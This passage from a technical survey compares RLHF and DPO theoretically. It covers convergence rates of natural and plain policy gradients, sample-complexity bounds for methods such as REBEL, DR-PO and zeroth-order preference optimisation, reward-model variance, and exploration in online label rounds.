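All these guarantees assume realisability. Shi and colleagues show that without it, the ranking depends on which class is too small, and that an example with three responses is enough to reverse it. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, π_ref is uniform, β = 0.1, and the restricted class has to score the third response halfway between the other two.

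If the restriction applies to the policy, its probabilities must be proportional to e^(x/2), e^(−x/2) and 1, where x is the only parameter to learn. The labels do not distinguish between the first two responses, so DPO learns x = 0, which leaves the policy uniform with J = 0.67. RLHF learns the rewards exactly and then moves nearly all the probability to one of the good responses, which gives J = 0.89. If the restriction applies to the reward model instead, the fitted reward is constant, so RLHF leaves the policy uniform. DPO's policy is unrestricted and reaches J = 0.96.

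Online DPO, which labels fresh responses, does not always improve on offline DPO when the policy is restricted. In a numerical example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, both converged to the same suboptimal policy. If the reward and policy classes have equivalent restrictions, RLHF and offline DPO reach the same policy, and online DPO can outperform both, as Shi and colleagues show with rewards of 24, 12 and 0. When both classes are too small and one contains the other, either RLHF or offline DPO can perform better.

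They also ran small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF outperformed online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen, but online DPO did better when the reward model was weak and the policy was fully trainable.

Shi and colleagues' sparse-reward result suggests a separate advantage for RLHF, because a reward model can exploit sparsity that DPO's implicit reward lacks. Sparsity reduces the statistical error ε in the bound C√ε, whereas Song and colleagues' separation concerns the coverage constant C. Nika and colleagues' comparison also concerns ε, but depends on the dimensions of the two model classes. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of the number of labels by training a reward model and a DPO policy on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, once for general quality and once for safety. On both tasks, the reward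 model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when labels were scarce.

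## How the error falls with each policy step on a fixed reward model

After the labels are collected and the reward model r̂ is frozen, only the policy changes. Its optimisation error, β KL(π_t ‖ π̂), falls at a rate that depends on the update rule and the step size. The results below assume exact gradients, computed by evaluating r̂ on every possible response and averaging over all of them. Real training estimates those averages from sampled responses, which adds noise.

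### The natural-gradient recursion

Take a single prompt and give each response y its own adjustable number θ(y), called a logit, with π(y) proportional to e^θ(y). The gradient of the learned objective with respect to θ(y) is

π(y) · [g(y) − average of g under π], where g(y) = r̂(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Plain gradient ascent adds η times this quantity to each logit, where η is the step size. Because of the factor π(y), the logits of rare responses barely move, however good those responses are. The natural gradient corrects for this by measuring the length of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. Technically, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which here cancels the factor π(y). Each logit then rises by η g(y), plus a constant that is the same for every response and so has no effect on the policy:

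log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η r̂(y) − ηβ log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant.

Subtracting log π_ref(y) from both sides leaves a recursion for the log-ratio to the reference policy. Each step multiplies the old log-ratio by 1 − ηβ and adds η r̂(y). The log-ratio is zero at the start, so after t steps it is a geometric sum:

log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)) = (1 − (1 − ηβ)^t) · r̂(y)/β + constant.

As t grows, this approaches r̂/β, the closed form for π̂. At every earlier step, the policy is the exact maximiser for the same learned reward with a larger KL strength, β/(1 − (1 − ηβ)^t), so stopping early has the same effect as training to completion with a heavier penalty.

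Suppose π_ref gives two responses equal probability, their learned rewards differ by 1, β = 0.25 and ηβ = 0.2.

| Steps | Probability of the better response | Equivalent KL strength | Optimisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | infinite | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.25 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.0005 |
| Limit | 0.982 | 0.25 | 0 |

A heavier penalty can help when r̂ is wrong. In the earlier example, where the reward model estimated a difference of 1 as 1.5, a run with ηβ = 0.2 passes almost exactly through the true optimum at step 5 and then overshoots it.

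The recursion also gives a bound. The log-probabilities of π_t and π̂ differ by (1 − ηβ)^t r̂/β, up to a constant. If learned rewards span a range R, a second-order expansion of the KL divergence gives

optimisation error ≤ R² (1 − ηβ)^(2t) / (8β).

This bound does not include the number of possible responses or their probabilities under π_ref. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for log-probabilities, whose largest error shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per step. The paper uses entropy regularisation, which is the KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Adding β log π_ref to the reward extends the result to any other reference policy.

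If ηβ = 1, the policy reaches π̂ in one step. This saves no work, because computing that step requires evaluating the closed form, which contains the intractable Z(x). In a related result for restricted policy classes, Gopalan and colleagues find that two-stage RLHF behaves much like a natural-gradient step when β is large enough to keep the policy close to π_ref.

For small step sizes, progress depends on the product ηβt. A run with ηβ = 0.001 needs about 2,230 steps to get as far as the run in the table got in 10. A step count from a theorem therefore means little without its step size and update rule.

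### Why plain gradient steps can be much slower

Plain gradient ascent on the same two responses, with the same η, takes about 100 steps to reach a probability of 0.97. It slows down towards the end because the gradient contains the product of the two probabilities, which is then close to zero.

A bad start makes the delay far worse. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) ran plain gradient ascent, without a penalty, on three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 steps just to escape from the second-best option. The average reward at the swapped start is 0.149, so the gradient is 0.01 × 0.851 ≈ 0.009 for the best option's logit and 0.05 × 0.751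 ≈ 0.038 for the second-best option's. The second-best option grows faster because the policy already chooses it more often. With the same step size of 0.4, the natural gradient would make the best option more likely than the second-best after 41 steps.

Mei and colleagues prove that without a penalty, the plain gradient's gap falls in proportion to 1/t, and that no better rate is possible. From a uniform start with A options, their upper bound is 5A²/t, which for 100 options guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after 5 million steps. With an entropy penalty, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, which this literature calls linear convergence. But that factor depends on c, a lower bound on the smallest probability the policy assigns to any option during training. With 1,000 options, c is at most 0.001, and at ηβ = 0.2 the bound takes at least 2,500 steps to fall by a factor of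 e.

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues prove that the natural gradient avoids this dependence even without a penalty. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent makes a sequence of choices and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. In the one-choice problems above, γ is 0. The table gives the number of steps that guarantees a gap of at most ε. The two rows with a penalty omit constants and logarithms, and the gap in those rows includes the penalty.

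| Update | Penalty | Steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, one choice, uniform start | None | 5A²/ε | Mei and colleagues |
| Plain gradient, one choice | Entropy | (1/(ηβc)) log(1/ε) | Mei and colleagues |
| Natural gradient | None | 2/((1 − γ)²ε) | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Natural gradient | Entropy | (1/(ηβ)) log(1/ε) | Cen and colleagues |

The 1/ε in the third row comes from responses with nearly equal rewards. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by Δ, the gap after t unpenalised natural-gradient steps is Δ/(1 + e^(ηtΔ)). This falls exponentially in t for any fixed Δ, but at each t some small Δ leaves a gap of about 0.28/(ηt). A penalty removes the problem because π̂ then splits its probability between near-tied responses instead of putting it all on one.

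Plain gradient ascent can do much worse than 1/t suggests when choices come in sequence. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct problems with at most three actions per state, exact gradients and a uniform starting policy. For γ above 0.96 and enough states, reducing the average gap to 0.07 takes at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

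steps, where |S| is the number of states and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The key states form a chain, and each takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places before it. If the first two states took 1,000 steps each, the third would take about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion. While a state waits for the others, the probability of its best action can become tiny. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, a 2023 survey with that title, gives this as the intuitive reason for the failure.

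These problems have no KL penalty, so they do not prove that RLHF with plain gradients takes exponential time, but they show that the constant in a term proportional to 1/t can be extremely large. A language model makes a long sequence of choices when it writes a response one token at a time, but the one-choice theory treats the whole response as a single action.

Li and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain the practical success of PPO, which they describe as based on the natural gradient. But PPO only approximates the natural gradient update, so the rates in the table aren't guaranteed for it.

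The rates also change when a policy has fewer parameters than there are choices. For policies built from a fixed set of features, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the unpenalised natural gradient's error falls as 1/√t, down to a floor set by estimation error and how well the features fit. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) recovers an exponential rate, again down to a floor, under extra conditions on the features.

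### Bounds that include steps for both RLHF and DPO

Nika and colleagues include both the number of labels and the number of training steps in one comparison. They assume finitely many prompts and responses, and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are linear in d_R known features. Policies are loglinear, meaning that log π(y|x) is linear in d_P features up to a constant for each prompt. Both methods train on n labels.

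Their main results, without constants, logarithms or coverage factors, are:

| Case | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward realisable, exact optimisation | √(d_R/n) | d_P/(βn) |
| Reward realisable, t training steps | √(d_R/n) + (1 − 1/n)^t + e^(−t)/β | d_P/(βn) + (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t |
| Reward not realisable, exact optimisation | √(d_R/n) + ε_app | d_P/(βn) + β KL(π_θ* ‖ π*) |

Every entry also has an extra term of order β KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref), where π_opt maximises true reward alone, because Nika and colleagues measure the final gap in reward without subtracting the KL penalty. RLHF can remove this term by setting β to zero if optimisation is exact, but not after a finite number of steps, because e^(−t)/β grows without limit as β shrinks. For DPO the statistical term also grows as β shrinks, and they recommend β of order √(d_P/n), which makes DPO's statistical error √(d_P/n).

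Three terms in the middle row contain t, but t is the number of online policy steps only in e^(−t)/β. In (1 − 1/n)^t, it is the number of steps spent fitting the reward model, and in DPO's term it is the number of supervised training steps on the fixed dataset. These last two terms fall slowly. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.1, a tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 steps for the reward model and 230,000 for DPO, and each step uses every label.

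Nika and colleagues extend the exact-optimisation results to sequences of choices in which each action has a predictable outcome. The rates keep the same form, but d_P is replaced by the number of features needed to describe how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. They argue that a simple reward can require complicated behaviour, so this number will often be much larger than d_R, which gives RLHF the advantage.

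### When the reward is not realisable

In the last row of the table, ε_app is the largest error of the best linear approximation to the true reward. Collecting more labels cannot remove this error from RLHF. DPO's extra term compares the optimal policy π* with its best loglinear fit, π_θ*. Nika and colleagues argue that reducing β in proportion to 1/√n can make this term vanish, provided that the KL divergence stays bounded.

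That condition is hard to meet because π* concentrates on the highest-reward responses as β falls, and a restricted policy may be unable to match it. By the identity derived at the start, β KL(π_θ* ‖ π*) equals the suboptimality gap of π_θ*, so it vanishes only if the fitted policy becomes nearly optimal. In Shi and colleagues' example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, DPO leaves the restricted policy uniform, and reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the gap from 0.29 to 0.33.

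The mix of comparisons in the dataset also matters, as in Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example. The term in the table can favour DPO only when the class contains good policies and the comparisons lead DPO to one of them.

### When the RLHF bound falls below DPO's

With realisable rewards, the middle row gives a number of policy steps. We set every omitted constant to 1, ignore the extra KL term, and assume that the reward model and DPO have both finished training. With n = 10,000, β = 0.1 and d_R = 10, RLHF's statistical error is √(10/10,000) ≈ 0.032, and its full bound is 0.032 + 10e^(−t).

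| Policy steps | RLHF bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.71 |
| 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 |

If d_P = 500, DPO's bound is 500/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.5, and RLHF's bound falls below it at step 4. The published formula uses the same t for both stages, which raises this to about 7,600 steps, nearly all of them needed for supervised training of the reward model.

If d_P = 10, DPO's bound is 0.01. RLHF's bound never falls below 0.032, so no number of policy steps is enough.

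This second result reflects the proofs more than the methods. If the reward model and the policy use the same ten features, and π_ref is loglinear, the reward and policy classes correspond one to one. Leaving aside limits on the size of the parameters, both methods then return the same policy once training is complete, so one can't have three times the error of the other. The bounds differ because the proof for DPO uses the squared error of the fit, while the proof for RLHF uses the error itself.

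RLHF also has a squared-error bound. The exact maximiser's suboptimality gap is β KL(π̂ ‖ π*), and the log-probabilities of π̂ and π* differ by (r̂ − r*)/β, up to a constant. By the same expansion as before, the gap is at most the largest variance of r̂ − r* under any policy on the path between π* and π̂, divided by 2β. With good coverage this bound is of order d_R/(βn), or 0.01 in the example, and the two methods tie. Nika and colleagues give a matching lower bound for their square-root rate, but it applies to reward without the KL penalty, so it does not rule out the faster rate here.

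### What the exponential rate assumes

The answer of four steps relies on a theorem whose conditions the example does not meet. Nika and colleagues assume that the policy's feature matrix, which has one column for each response to each training prompt, has full column rank. That requires at least as many features as columns. With 10,000 prompts and two possible responses to each, d_P must be at least 20,000, so neither 500 nor 10 is large enough. DPO's bound at d_P = 20,000 is 20, which is far more than the whole range of the rewards and therefore too loose to be a useful comparison.

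Nika and colleagues reply that developers can always construct features that satisfy the condition. But with such features, the policy can set the probability of every response to every training prompt separately, and adding them increases the DPO bound in the comparison.

The rate also has a hidden constant. Their update multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix built from the features, which resembles the natural gradient but leaves out the policy's current probabilities. The factor that the natural gradient cancels therefore remains, and the proof, which follows Mei and colleagues, again depends on the smallest probability of any response. With Y possible responses and policy parameters of length at most B, the appendix gives a rate of e^(−C(t−1)), where

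C = (1/Y) exp(−1/β − 4(B + 1/β)√Y).

For two responses, B = 1 and β = 0.1, C is about 2 × 10⁻³², so the error bound takes about 5 × 10³¹ steps to fall by a factor of e. At β = 1, it takes about 450,000 steps. Training would probably be much faster, since C comes from a crude worst-case estimate of the smallest probability, but the theorem does not prove that four steps are enough.

A true natural gradient repairs the calculation. The recursion derived for one prompt also holds on all the training prompts at once if the policy's features can express both r̂ and log π_ref. Nika and colleagues already assume this for their DPO bound, and it doesn't require 20,000 features. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimisation error is at most 1.25(1 − ηβ)^(2t). Adding the statistical error of 0.032, the RLHF bound passes below DPO's 0.5 after

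- 3 steps at ηβ = 0.2
- 49 steps at ηβ = 0.01
- 491 steps at ηβ = 0.001.

These counts still use the statistical bounds with their constants set to 1. Each step also requires solving a system of equations with as many unknowns as the policy has parameters, which is easy for 500 parameters but impractical for billions. The gradient and the Fisher matrix average over every possible response to every training prompt, whereas language model training uses only sampled responses.

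## What changes when gradients are estimated from sampled responses

To estimate a gradient, the learner samples N responses from the current policy, multiplies each one's score by the gradient of its log-probability, and averages the results. It usually first subtracts a baseline, such as the average score, from each score. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient unchanged but can make the estimate much less noisy. The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/N.

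This noise keeps the average optimisation error from reaching zero. In the previous section's example, two equally likely responses had learned rewards that differed by 1, with β = 0.25 and ηβ = 0.2, and ten exact natural-gradient steps reduced the optimisation error to 0.0005. If each step instead estimates the reward difference with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5, the average error settles near 0.001 however long training continues, because each step multiplies the effect of earlier noise by 0.8 but also adds new noise. Four times as many rollouts per step would cut this remaining error to a quarter. Halving the step size would roughly halve it, but training would need about twice as many steps to get there.

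Bias is harder to deal with because it doesn't average out. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) identify two sources of it in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*. Many algorithms estimate future reward with a critic, a second network that is never perfectly accurate, and they cut off sums that should continue indefinitely. In the two-response example, overestimating the reward difference by 0.1 at every step would move the final log-odds from 4 to 4.4, and more steps or rollouts wouldn't correct this.

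### A bound for neural networks

The 2024 analysis by Gaur and colleagues has a separate term for each source of error. It treats online RLHF as a nested problem. The outer task is to find the reward model that best predicts preferences between responses from the policy that is optimal for that same reward model. The algorithm makes T_r updates to the reward model and takes T_p policy steps before each update.

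The exact outer gradient depends on how the optimal policy changes with the reward, and computing this requires second derivatives. The algorithm avoids them by using a penalty approximation with a parameter σ. A smaller σ makes the approximation more accurate but also magnifies the noise in the estimates, because the formula divides by σ.

If Φ is the outer objective, the squared gap between its best value and the value reached is at most the sum of these terms, without constants and logarithms:

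| Term | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| 1/T_r² | Too few reward-model updates |
| 1/(σ²T_p²) | Too few policy steps per reward-model update |
| 1/(σ²n_s) | Only n_s sampled actions (tokens, for a language model) per policy step |
| 1/B | Only B labelled pairs per batch |
| σ² | The penalty approximation |
| ε_bias + ε_approx² | Limits on what the policy and critic can represent |
| D⁷/m^(1/6) | A critic with finite width m and depth D |

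Gaur and colleagues reduce each of the first five terms to ε by setting σ² = ε, T_r = ε^(−1/2), T_p = ε^(−1), n_s = ε^(−2) and B = ε^(−1). The total number of sampled actions is then n_s × T_p × T_r = ε^(−7/2). Much of this is due to the penalty, because with σ² = ε the sampling term is 1/(εn_s), and reducing it to ε takes ε^(−2) samples at every policy step.

With ε = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, the run has 10 reward-model updates, 1,000 policy steps and 10 million sampled actions. It also collects 100 new labelled pairs at every policy step, about 100,000 in all, so the reward model isn't frozen in the way the previous section assumed. Since ε limits the squared gap, the run guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.1. Halving that limit takes 128 times as many sampled actions.

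Φ measures how well the reward model predicts preferences, so this is not a bound on the suboptimality gap. The terms in the last two rows don't shrink with more training. With the constant again set to 1, a critic of depth 2 would need a width of about 4 × 10²⁴ to bring its term down to 0.01. The proof also assumes that the gradient of Φ is at least proportional to the remaining gap, which rules out getting stuck at a poor local optimum.

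Later analyses of the nested problem need fewer samples, with Gaur and colleagues (2025) reducing the total to order ε^(−3). Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) reach ε^(−2) in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*. They use the closed form of the optimal policy to write down the outer gradient, which removes the penalty and its trade-off with noise. They also drop the assumption about the gradient of Φ. Without it, the gradient can be small while Φ is far from its best value, so the lower sample count isn't automatically a stronger guarantee.

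### REBEL: policy steps as regression

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, avoid the natural gradient's costly matrix inversion by solving a regression instead. At each step, the algorithm samples two responses y and y′ to each prompt, scores both with the reward model, and picks the next policy π to minimise the sum of

[(1/η)(log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x))) − (r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y′))]².

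Like DPO, REBEL cancels the intractable Z(x) by taking a difference between two responses. But it fits numerical scores instead of binary labels, and it compares each policy with the previous one, π_t, instead of with π_ref. If the fit is exact, the new policy is proportional to π_t exp(ηr̂), which is a natural-gradient step without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues also show that applying one step of Gauss-Newton, a standard least-squares method, to the regression gives the usual natural-gradient formula, with the score of y′ acting as a baseline for y.

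With exact regressions the gap falls as 1/t. With imperfect ones, Gao and colleagues prove that at least one of the first t policies falls short of any comparison policy by at most order

√(1/t) + √(C·e).

Here e is the regression's mean-square error on new pairs, and C is the largest ratio of the comparison policy's probabilities to those of the distribution that supplies y′. That distribution can be a fixed dataset or the current policy. The gap is measured in learned reward, so it does not include errors in r̂.

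For a reward and policy that are linear in d features, e is typically of order d divided by the number of pairs per step. With d = 10 and C = 8, reducing both terms to 0.1 takes 100 steps with 8,000 pairs each, or 800,000 pairs. Halving both terms takes 16 times as many pairs. More steps with the same batch size reduce only the first term. In one chat experiment, Gao and colleagues used 32 pairs per step. With that batch size, the second term in this example would be about 1.6, which is more than the range of a reward between 0 and 1.

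This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the reward model's scores contain no label noise. Kim and colleagues argue that fitting such scores can give errors of order 1/n instead of 1/√n. In the linear example, ten suitably varied pairs would determine all ten parameters exactly.

In experiments on TL;DR with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL had a win rate of 70.2%, compared with 67.4% for PPO and 53.7% for DPO.

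### DR-PO: restarting from offline responses

A policy that always starts from the prompt may rarely reach the partial responses that could lead to a very good ending. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces DR-PO, an algorithm that starts many rollouts partway through a response. DR-PO picks a response from an offline dataset, cuts it off at a random token and has the current policy finish it. It then fits a critic to the reward model's scores and takes a natural-gradient step with a KL penalty.

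Suppose responses are H tokens long, the total reward is at most 1, n preference labels train the reward model and each policy step uses N rollouts. Leaving out constants and logarithms of the class sizes, Chang and colleagues bound the shortfall in true reward by

κ(√C₁ + √C₂)/√n + H√(C₃/N) + H^(3/2) log C₃/√t + βH log C₃.

The four terms come from the reward model, the critic, the finite number of steps and the KL penalty. κ is a constant that grows with the range of rewards. C₁ measures how well the offline data cover the comparison policy's complete responses, and C₃ measures how well they cover its individual token choices. DR-PO can therefore compete with any policy that the offline data cover.

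C₂ is a local coverage constant like the one in Song and colleagues' bound, but its radius, t/β, grows with the number of steps. More steps reduce the optimisation error but also allow the policy to move further from the reference, where the reward model may be wrong. For 53-token summaries, C₃ = 8 and a target gap of 0.1, the published formula gives 2.3 billion policy steps, which makes the radius nearly 8 trillion. No realistic language model gives any token a probability low enough for that limit to exclude a policy, so C₂ is in effect the global constant that the KL penalty was supposed to avoid.

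Chang and colleagues' experiments were far more encouraging. On TL;DR, again with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DR-PO had a win rate of 70.2%, compared with 62.3% for PPO, at nearly the same KL divergence from the reference policy. However, the theorem assumes natural-gradient steps and restarts from the reference policy's own responses. The experiments used PPO-style updates and restarted from summaries written by people, so some of the gain may come from the better starting text.

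### Estimating gradients directly from preferences

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) estimates the policy gradient without a reward model. The algorithm moves all d policy parameters a distance μ in a random direction v. It then samples N pairs of responses, one from the original policy and one from the changed policy, and annotators provide M labels for each pair. The share of labels favouring the changed policy's response estimates the probability that it wins, and inverting the preference model converts this probability into a reward difference. The gradient estimate is the average reward difference multiplied by (d/μ)v.

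The inversion introduces bias because it is nonlinear. If two responses differ in reward by 1, the estimate of that difference from 100 labels averages about 1.01. Collecting more labels per pair removes this error, but collecting more pairs may not. The error is then multiplied by d/μ, which is 10,000 when d = 1,000 and μ = 0.1. A larger μ reduces this factor but means measuring the slope over too long a distance, so Zhang and Ying choose an intermediate value.

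At a randomly chosen step, they bound the expected squared length of the gradient by order

Hd/t + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd^(3/2)/√N.

Bringing each term down to ε takes about Hd/ε steps, d⁴/ε² labels per pair and H²d³/ε² pairs per step. The product is d⁸H³/ε⁵ labels, up to logarithmic factors. With only d = 100 parameters, H = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 10²¹ labels. Every policy step needs new labels, so t and K are equal here.

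A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a good policy. In Mei and colleagues' example with three options, plain gradient ascent stayed near the second-best option for thousands of steps. The method's main advantage is that it works when actions have random consequences, where DPO's closed form fails. In a simulated grid world of this kind, it averaged a return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for PPO and −4.13 for DPO, using a million simulated labels per update.

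### When a reward model's scores are too similar

Policy gradients can be tiny even without sampling error. As in the previous section, the gradient for each response's logit is π(y) times the difference between its score and the average. If nearly all of the policy's responses have similar scores, that difference is small for the common responses and π(y) is small for the rest. The variance of the scores over the policy's responses therefore limits the size of the gradient.

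This variance has little to do with how accurately the reward model ranks responses. Consider two reward models, both with scores that range from −1 to 1:

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Scores from model 1 | Scores from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | About 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | About 50% | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| y₃ | One in a million | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Model 1 ranks every pair correctly, while model 2 ranks y₂ and y₃ in the wrong order. But the variance of the scores is about 0.0001 under model 1 and 1 under model 2. With η = 0.1 and no KL penalty, plain gradient ascent takes about 3,300 steps to raise the probability of y₁ to 90% using model 1, and about 33 using model 2.

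In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the training time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least of order v^(−1/3), where v is this variance under the initial policy, averaged over training prompts. Dividing v by 10,000 raises the lower bound about 22-fold. The actual slowdown can be greater, as it is here. They also prove that, for policies with one logit per response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. Because v also depends on the policy, the same reward model can train one language model quickly and another slowly.

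A step size 100 times larger would fix the three-response example, but a real policy shares one step size across thousands of prompts, and the reward model may separate responses well on some and hardly at all on others. Razin and colleagues note that the natural gradient would avoid the flat landscape in theory. In the example it would help only partly. Each step adds η times the score difference to the log-odds, so model 1 would still need about 1,100 steps at η = 0.1.

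Low variance can also affect where training ends. Model 1 ranks perfectly, but the rewards it assigns to y₁ and y₂ differ by only 0.02, when the true difference is 1. So at β = 0.1, the policy that maximises model 1's penalised objective produces y₁ only 55% of the time.

Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, using another model's scores as the true reward. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations cover only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. For the first couple of passes, training with some of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, but those gains levelled off sooner. Reward models trained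 entirely on comparisons of the initial policy's responses had a variance of 0.63, twice that of models trained on other systems' responses.

### Taking several steps on one batch

When developers take several gradient steps on one batch to generate fewer rollouts, every step after the first uses responses from an old policy μ. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, work out when such updates can still be correct. They require the update to be consistent, meaning that its expected value is zero once the policy is optimal. An inconsistent update pushes the policy away from the optimum even with unlimited data.

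The analysis covers updates that multiply each response's log-probability gradient by a weight and by an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline for the prompt, and it finds that only two designs of this kind can be consistent.

One method gives each response a weight that, at the optimum, is proportional to π(y|x)/μ(y|x). This ratio is the product of the ratios for individual tokens, so its variance can grow exponentially with length. If those ratios were independent, each with mean 1 and variance 0.05, the weight of a 500-token response would have a variance of about 4 × 10¹⁰.

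The alternative is to include the KL penalty in the reward and use the average penalised reward over the batch as the baseline. By the identity behind DPO, the best policy's penalised reward, r(x,y) − β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), equals β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt. In the two-response example with β = 0.25, it is 0.83 for both responses. Every advantage is therefore zero at the optimum, whichever policy generated the responses. Without the penalty, no baseline can do this unless all the rewards are equal. The argument holds only when actions have predictable outcomes, as they do in text generation, where choosing a token appends it to the text.

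Consistency is a weak property because, away from the optimum, the update can point in a different direction from the true gradient. But Cao and colleagues show that the update is also, up to a constant factor, the gradient of an ordinary loss, namely the variance of the penalised reward among responses to the same prompt. Since a variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, this loss amounts to REBEL's regression with π_ref in place of π_t and 1/β in place of η. Repeated steps on one batch therefore approach the solution of a single regression.

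Cao and colleagues prove two guarantees for that solution, for n prompts and several scored responses per prompt. Both assume that the best policy is in the class, that the total reward lies between 0 and H, and that β log(π/π_ref) stays between −L and L. Constants and the allowed failure probability are omitted here.

| Baseline | Bound on the gap | Responses the batch must cover |
|---|---|---|
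| Batch average | (H + L)√((1 + C_all) log\|Π\| / n) | Those of every policy in the class |
| Batch average minus a small constant | (C_π + (H + L)² log 𝒩) / √n | Those of the comparison policy only |

C_all and C_π measure coverage by chi-squared divergence, and |Π| and 𝒩 measure the size of the policy class. Lowering the baseline pulls the policy slightly towards the responses in the batch, which acts as pessimism. The required reduction in the baseline shrinks as 1/√n. The second guarantee also needs the policy class to contain certain blends of any two of its members, which neural networks don't automatically satisfy.

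Neither bound contains a step count. Extra gradient steps on a batch bring the policy closer to the regression's solution, but the quality of that solution depends on n and on how well μ's responses cover the relevant policies. With the plain average as baseline, the batch has to cover every policy in the class, a requirement similar to DPO's need for global coverage.

A run that takes four gradient steps on each of 1,000 batches has t = 4,000, but it isn't equivalent to 4,000 online updates. Under REBEL's theorem it has 1,000 updates, because each regression is one update however many gradient steps it takes to solve. If the steps are so small that the policy barely changes within a batch, four steps on one batch move the policy about as far as one step on each of four new batches would. But the steps on one batch share the same sampling noise, which four separate batches would partly average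 out.

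## How the error falls with rounds of new preference labels

New labels can correct a reward model's mistakes about responses that its existing labels rarely include, which extra policy steps cannot do. The standard theory of label rounds assumes that in each round the learner collects one labelled pair or a small batch, refits the reward model, and adopts the policy that exactly maximises the learned objective. The optimisation error is therefore zero, and the only count left is K, the number of label rounds.

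### Why sampling from the current policy can fail

The simplest plan, used in online DPO, is to draw both responses from the current policy, have them labelled, retrain and repeat. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that, on a problem with only two responses, the gap of online DPO can stay at 1/8 or more for the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, with a probability that does not shrink as β does. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

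The cause is a good response that π_ref almost never produces. Suppose β = 0.01, B's reward is 1 higher than A's, and π_ref produces B about four times in a million. The best policy almost always produces B, and its objective is about 0.87 higher than π_ref's. But a learner that samples two responses per round from a policy close to π_ref needs about 134,000 rounds, on average, to sample B once, and until then it only compares A with itself.

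The usual remedy is optimism, which means the learner acts on the most favourable reward estimates that its data still allow. The resulting policy is good if those estimates are right; otherwise it recommends responses the learner knows little about, so the new labels are informative. In the example, an optimistic learner switches to B once B's most favourable reward exceeds A's by about 0.13, which is β times the log of the odds against B. This can happen within a few rounds, because each new label involving A narrows the range of rewards that A could have.

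### A regret proof in outline

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) outlines the standard proof and then improves on it. In its setting, the learner receives a noisy score for each response instead of a preference label.

**Confidence set.** After each round, the learner fits r̂ by least squares and keeps every reward function that is close to r̂ on the responses scored so far. With high probability, this set contains the true reward r*. At a response y, the functions in the set differ from r̂ by at most a bonus b(y) = W·u(y). The width W grows only logarithmically with K and the number N of candidate reward functions. The uncertainty u(y) is large when two candidates can have similar values on the past data but different values at y.

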